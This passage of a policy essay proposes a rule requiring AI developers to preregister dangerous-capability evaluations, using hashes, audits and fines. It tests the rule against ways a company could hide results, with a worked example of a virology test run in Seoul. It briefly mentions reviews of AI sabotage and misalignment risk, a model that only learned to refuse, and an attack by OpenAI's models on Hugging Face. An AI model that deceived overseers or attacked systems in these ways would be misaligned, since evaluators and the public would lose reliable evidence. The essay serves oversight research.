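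These arrangements are designed to test a model, not to find out which tests the developer has already run. A government that wanted to know could use its legal powers instead, as California's attorney general did when he subpoenaed OpenAI. A subpoena doesn't need the company's consent, but it usually comes after something has gone wrong.

### What redaction protects and what it costs

METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the confidential details might help rival developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but gave the same reason for them and added that the details were commercially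 sensitive.

This argument is stronger here than it would be for most products. If the danger is that AI research is speeding up, publishing a guide to speeding it up would add to the danger. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the company would have wanted them even if they did nothing for safety. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed to the redactions.

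There is a better case for redacting dangerous details, such as the steps in making a virus or an unpatched flaw in a company's defenses. Readers also usually lose less from these redactions. A developer can publish a model's score on a bioweapons test, the experts' score and the testing method while keeping the questions secret. In METR's assessment, the training data and internal metrics were the evidence, so removing them left readers with little to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether progress will keep accelerating.

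In general, the redactions do not seem to have hidden bad news about Anthropic, since the company let METR publish the criticism of its August report. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently if they had been able to see it.

Giving outside reviewers access to secrets also makes leaks more likely. In 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) describes precautions such as restricting information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it only by codename. These precautions make outside access less risky, but a developer can reasonably be slower to share its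 training methods than its test scores.

### Vouching for evidence that stays secret

METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. So readers know roughly where the gaps are, even though METR found some of them hard to describe without revealing confidential information.

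A statement like this is also useful when there is little to hide. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report said so. Without that statement, readers could not have told whether the report was complete or heavily edited.

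Reviewers can also judge the redactions if they see both versions of a document, as METR did for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). They could then state whether the public version gives a fair picture, which is the question the August report raised. One way to do this without revealing much would be to agree on a few questions before the review starts. For example, the reviewer might publish whether the company's private estimate of its speed-up was below 1.5, between 1.5 and 1.9, or above 1.9. An answer of "above 1.9" would have warned readers in August without disclosing any training data.

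A second reader could check an outside reviewer's conclusions. METR proposed in 2025 that developers could share sensitive information with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to a summary by PulseAugur. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report on Anthropic. Someone who read the report could check whether the evidence supports its conclusions without making any of it public.

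Redactions could also expire. The reviewer could publish a digital fingerprint of the full report, a short code, computed from the file, that would change if anyone altered a word. A year later, when the details were less useful to competitors, the reviewer could release the full text, and anyone could use the code to confirm that it was unaltered. The developer would have to agree to the release date before the review, because it would have little reason to agree after an embarrassing one.

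None of this helps if the developer can suppress the review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic didn't, but readers might not have known if it had. Vetoed reviews create the same problem as hidden tests, and announcing each review when it begins would largely solve it.

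## A reporting rule built from these cases and tested against ways round it

No AI law yet requires developers to publicly list each evaluation before they run it. Researchers have proposed a voluntary version, and some already timestamp their own plans in a way outsiders can check later.

### PREP-Eval, a protocol for registering evaluations

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, adapt preregistration from medicine and psychology to AI. Suppose a team wants to know whether a model can spot mistakes in virology experiments. Under the protocol, it works through six phases:

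1. The team states why it is running the evaluation, what it will measure and how precise the answer must be.
2. It chooses a test, justifies the choice and specifies how it will analyze the answers.
3. It writes a project plan and submits everything so far to a repository that records the date.
4. It tries the test on a small scale, fixes any problems and collects the full data, noting each change.
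5. It carries out the planned analysis and checks how uncertain the results are.
6. It draws conclusions and files a final report next to the plan, explaining every departure from it.

The team can make the phase 3 registration public or show it only to chosen reviewers. It isn't binding, so the team may change its methods or explore something unplanned as long as the final report explains this. Critics complain that preregistration takes too much work at the start. Carro and colleagues reply that a team is better off finding a flaw in its plan before it pays for the data.

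A developer could run a test secretly and register the plan only after seeing the result. Carro and colleagues suggest that reviewers can prevent this by asking for small changes to the plan, so that the old data no longer fit it. That might work for a psychology experiment with 500 volunteers, but an AI developer could rerun the changed test overnight, already knowing roughly what to expect.

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol also suits some evaluations badly. They exclude purely exploratory work, tests on very short timelines and routine tests with settled methods, which together make up much of what a developer does before a release. The protocol is also less suitable for human uplift studies, for which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines. Uplift studies need volunteers and usually take weeks, so they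 are the AI evaluations most like drug trials and the easiest to register.

One of the guidelines sets the bar for a new causal claim at a significance level of 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. This protects readers from false alarms, but in a safety test a developer could use it to dismiss a real danger that a small study had measured imprecisely. A reporting rule should therefore require the estimate and its margin of error whether or not the result is significant.

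Few evaluators seem to preregister so far. Carro and colleagues tried the protocol on five studies that other researchers had already finished and on one imaginary case. They cite a 2024 statement by the UK's AI Security Institute that it uses preregistration to work faster while maintaining quality. Two of the ten people who wrote the protocol work at the European Commission's AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity.

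### Dated hashes of secret plans

A developer that can't publish its plan before a test can publish a hash of it, which is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different code. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code or to find another file with the same code. When the developer later reveals the plan, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the plan hasn't changed.

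In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published hashes for software flaws that were too dangerous to describe until someone had fixed them. They cautioned that a hash shows only that Anthropic had a file at the time, which could be empty. Anthropic (2026) now keeps a public ledger of such hashes, which had 7,349 entries on November 2. If the company withdraws an entry, the hash and date stay visible. But outsiders have to trust the dates, which come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash.

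An independent timestamp would solve this. Manifund's *PRML*, a funding appeal, describes a tool that hashes a nine-field evaluation plan and has an outside authority timestamp it. The tool can't yet connect the plan to evidence from the run, and by late August 2026 no customer had paid to try it. Its developer also read 29 published case studies from a Singapore program that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, and found only three from which a reader could work out the decision rule.

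Some researchers have built the missing connection for their own experiments. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the command that starts an experiment works only if the plan matches the committed version exactly. The software in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) records in each run's log which version of the rules it followed, and one run began 18 seconds after the researchers committed the rules. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) also covers the model itself. Before opening the test data in two of its three studies, the researchers committed a hash of every checkpoint they would score. These methods take little effort, but the researchers controlled their own software, and a developer with the same control could cheat.

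A rule would need to address two other weaknesses of hashes. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) used the hash function MD5. Since 2004 people have known how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a dishonest developer could prepare two plans and reveal the convenient one. A short plan is also easy to guess from its hash. If a plan names one of 50 benchmarks, one of 20 checkpoints and one of ten numbers of attempts, a rival could hash all 10,000 combinations and quickly find the one that matches. Adding a long string of random characters to the file before hashing it prevents this.

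The most serious weakness is that a developer could commit to 20 plans by hash and reveal only the one that fits its results. A hash therefore helps against selective disclosure only if the developer must eventually reveal every plan, at least to a regulator.

### The draft rule

The following rule is built from the cases in medicine, tobacco, chemicals and AI. No existing law or proposal has all its parts, and its numbers are only suggestions.

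| Part | What the developer must do | Main precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Report tests on any model in a covered line of descent, whichever company in the group runs them | The chemical law, which depends on what a company knows |
| Dated entry | File a plan before each major evaluation | Drug trial registration |
| Full count | Report every run it starts and every version it tests | Private variants on Chatbot Arena |
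| Outside results | Collect and report results from contractors and affiliates | Philip Morris's laboratory in Cologne |
| Minimum tests | Run a fixed set at fixed points in training | Trigger points in the EU's code of practice |
| Confidential tier | Send full results to a regulator and publish an outline | California's summaries on internal use |
| Audits | Let auditors compare computing records with the entries | The Oxford audit of drug trials |
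| Amnesty | Hand over old results by a deadline for a small fixed fee | EPA's 1991 program |

A line of descent starts with a pre-training run that the developer expects to pass a computing threshold. It includes every checkpoint, every later version and any model trained mainly on their outputs. The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, has a narrower version of this idea. It counts the computing power of the original training run and of any substantial modification when deciding whether a model is covered, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The draft rule covers even the first checkpoint, long before the model reaches the threshold.

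Each entry lists the test, the checkpoint's hash, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, the scoring rule and the result that would alarm the developer. It should also explain why the method suits its purpose, as Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends. The public sees the date, the kind of danger, the hash of the full plan and the day the result is due. The regulator gets the result within 30 days, or within five if it reaches the alarming level. When the group releases any model from the line, it must publish all of the line's results in broad bands, such as "below expert level".

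The count includes runs that the developer abandons. Otherwise the developer could stop a test as soon as the early answers looked bad and report only the runs that went well. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) includes a similar rule in its protocol for checking discoveries by AI research agents. Every audit that starts, even an unfinished one, uses up part of a fixed allowance for error.

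Totals can change how readers see a result. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) criticized Anthropic for showing a "highlight reel" of the flaws its model had found without disclosing how often the model had wrongly flagged sound code. By November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. The rate may be lower among the rest, since Anthropic sends the most serious candidates for review first, but readers can see how many remain unchecked.

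The amnesty would cover past tests on models still in use or with descendants in use. EPA's version did little to persuade a company that feared lawsuits. Under the draft rule, old results would go to the confidential tier, so companies should report more of them. But people harmed by a model might not learn that the evidence exists.

### Cheap, constant and hard to define

The most practical objection to a registry is that AI evaluations are run far more often than drug trials. A developer can run a benchmark hundreds of times in a week, and filling in a form each time would be absurd.

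Software can do most of this work. A developer that runs the same 300 biology questions on each of 40 checkpoints would file one standing plan, and its testing software would add a dated line for each run. The examples in which software checks the plan before starting a run suggest this is feasible. Standing plans also cover the routine tests for which PREP-Eval is a poor fit.

Defining an evaluation is harder. If the definition depends on a test's purpose, a developer can avoid reporting the test by calling it debugging. The draft rule counts any run that scores a covered model on at least 50 tasks related to a listed danger, whatever its purpose. It adds together runs within a month on models in the same line of descent, so a developer can't escape the rule by splitting 200 tasks into five batches of 40.

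Any such number is crude, and a developer can stay just below it. But a better definition could take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the US still has no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks.

The Institute for Security and Technology also notes that even tests for biological and cyber capabilities lack agreed methods. This weakens the minimum set of tests, because a regulator would have to choose from imperfect ones and replace them often. But if every developer ran the same imperfect test at the same points in training, the regulator could still compare results across developers, which it can't do if each developer picks its own tests.

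### Secrets, hazards and exploratory tests

Rivals could learn something from even a short public outline. If many biology entries appeared in one week, they might guess that a new model is nearly ready. The regulator could reduce this risk by publishing entries in quarterly batches, with code numbers in place of model names. Readers would learn about a test later, but the independent date stamp would still show when the developer filed the plan.

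A regulator with a large collection of alarming results would also attract spies and thieves, but it doesn't need to hold the most dangerous details. The developer can keep the questions and the model's answers on its own machines and give the regulator their hashes. An inspector who visits later can use the hashes to check that nobody has altered the files.

Under the draft rule, a developer can ask the regulator to withhold a detail, but it can't remove the entry's date, the kind of danger or the number of runs. Developers will probably ask for more secrecy than this. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

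A duty to report can also discourage companies from looking for problems, as economists have long argued. The draft rule therefore requires less for small exploratory tests. A researcher who tries 20 worrying questions on a new checkpoint doesn't have to file a plan. The developer must report the answers only if someone who understood them would see evidence of serious danger, and then only to the regulator.

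This reduces the deterrent to exploratory testing but doesn't remove it. If the regulator responded to every honest report by demanding a month of extra tests, staff would soon learn not to try the 20 questions. The minimum set guarantees some testing for known dangers, but new dangers usually come to light through exploratory tests, which a rule can't require.

### A high score in Seoul

An example shows how the rule would work. A Californian developer owns a company in Seoul. In March the Seoul company tests a checkpoint on 100 virology questions. The checkpoint scores 62%, compared with an average of 40% for human experts. The developer keeps training, tries to remove the dangerous knowledge, and in September releases a version that scores 30%.

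If the group follows the rule, the Seoul company files an entry before the test and names 50% as the alarming level. The regulator receives the score within five days. In September the developer must publish both results in bands, so the public learns that an earlier version performed above expert level.

The regulator can then ask for a new test of the released version, run without its safeguards and after a little retraining on biology. If the score jumps back to 60%, the model had only learned to refuse, and anyone who stole a copy could undo that.

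Now suppose the group wants to hide the March result and tries each of the seven ways round a reporting rule.

A company can't escape the reporting duty by running the test in Seoul, because the duty covers the whole corporate group. The regulator can fine the Californian parent even if it can't inspect the Korean office. But it would have trouble proving that the test took place, particularly if Korean law restricted what the office could hand over.

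The rule covers the large model's checkpoints from the start of its training run, but a developer could test earlier than that. It could train a much smaller model first and use that model's test results to estimate what the large one will be able to do. The small model has its own pre-training run below the threshold, so the rule doesn't cover it unless the developer's forecast counts as evidence of serious danger.

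Releasing the weaker model doesn't let the developer withhold the March result, because it was due within days of the test, not at release. The developer would still have to give the regulator that result even if it abandoned the model and started again.

The developer could give the checkpoint to an outside company and ask not to hear the score. To prevent this, the draft rule allows outside companies access to an unreleased model only under a contract that requires them to report their results directly to the regulator. A company that breaks its contract, or never signs one, could still keep the result secret.

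A developer cannot avoid the rule by relabeling a test as debugging, because the rule defines a test by its tasks. Training leaves a larger gap. Developers often train a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success, so a developer that trains on biology problems sees the success rate rise without running a separate test. The draft rule could count those scores as results, but auditors would have to look through huge training logs to find them.

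The Seoul company can't switch to an easier scoring rule after seeing the 62%, but it could choose one in advance, or allow the model too little computing time to do well, and then report the low score honestly. The minimum tests limit this, and an auditor could repeat a few tests with more effort.

The group could decide not to test for virology at all, but the minimum set of tests includes it. The developer can still avoid testing for any danger that nobody has added to that set.

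### Comparing entries with computing records

Hiding the Seoul test by simply not filing an entry is the easiest method of all, and audits are the main defense against it. Suppose the group's computing records show 200 evaluation runs in a quarter, and five of them, including the one in Seoul, have no entry. Auditors pick 40 runs at random and look for the matching entries. The chance that they find at least one of the five is

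1 − (160/200 × 159/199 × 158/198 × 157/197 × 156/196) = 68%

Each fraction is the chance that one more unreported run is among the 160 the auditors don't check. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, they would have to check 90 runs. A group that left out five runs every quarter would have only about a 1% chance of getting through four audits of 40 runs each. But if the Seoul test is the only missing run, the auditors have only a 20% chance of finding it in a single audit.

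The auditors can do better by choosing where to look. If the records show that all five missing runs are among 50 that used biology questions, checking 40 of those 50 would almost certainly find at least one. Software could also compare all 200 runs with the entries and leave people to judge the doubtful cases.

A developer that knew which runs the auditors would choose could quickly file entries for them. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) registered its protocol and then used a public randomness beacon, which issues an unpredictable number every 30 seconds, to set the random choices in its experiment. Auditors could use a beacon to choose their 40 runs after the developer had handed over a final list of its runs and entries.

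All this arithmetic assumes the records include all 200 runs. If the five unreported runs took place on machines that keep no records, auditors who check every record will find only the 195 runs that were properly reported.

Measuring the group's total computing use wouldn't reveal such a small test. A data center with 100,000 chips provides 2.4 million chip-hours a day, and a test that occupies eight chips for an hour would be too small to notice. Access to the model is a better clue, because the Seoul company needs either a copy of the checkpoint or a connection to it. Developers worry about theft, so they have their own reason to track who can access their models. Auditors could start from those access logs and ask each company on the list for its testing records. A developer could falsify the logs too, but that would weaken its own security and involve more employees in the secret.

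Auditors also need to know that the results in the entries are real. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits in which a developer sometimes passed off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Auditors who could see inside the model were much better at catching this, and extra data or computing power didn't make up for a lack of access. The experiment used 1,500 small models, so the result may not carry over to large ones.

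The rule would have to guarantee this access, because companies offer much less when they set the terms. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public.

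### Enforcement without an approval step

The draft rule can't rely on an approval step like the FDA's, because AI developers in the US don't need permission to release a model. In August 2026, the White House finalized its voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it hadn't published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system, though outsiders can't tell which models it covers. Developers can also opt out of voluntary testing, as Anthropic did in September when it declined to submit its latest model to a British institute (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

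Congress could create an approval step. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before selling them. The milder FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* adds that developers would have to register and that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model in an emergency. The draft rule would fit well with a registration requirement like this, since a developer with overdue results could lose its registration.

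Without an approval step, the rule depends more on fines, which would have to be large. Suppose hiding the Seoul result is worth $50 million to the developer, and the audit has a 20% chance of finding it. A fine deters the developer only if it exceeds $250 million. California's maximum of $1 million is too small, but a fine of 3% of turnover, like the EU's, would be enough for any company with a turnover above about $8.3 billion. Whistleblowers would raise the chance of discovery, so a smaller fine would be enough. The fines should start automatically on the day a result becomes overdue, unlike the FDA's daily fines, which can start only after a formal notice.

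Other organizations could set their own conditions, as medical journals did for drug trials. A government department could buy only models whose developers have no overdue results. The owners of private benchmarks could license their questions only for registered tests, and insurers could ask for the list of entries before covering a developer. PRML's developer is counting on something similar, and plans to stop active work on the tool unless, by February 2027, someone requires its receipts before accepting an evaluation, pays to use it, or builds it into their own testing software.
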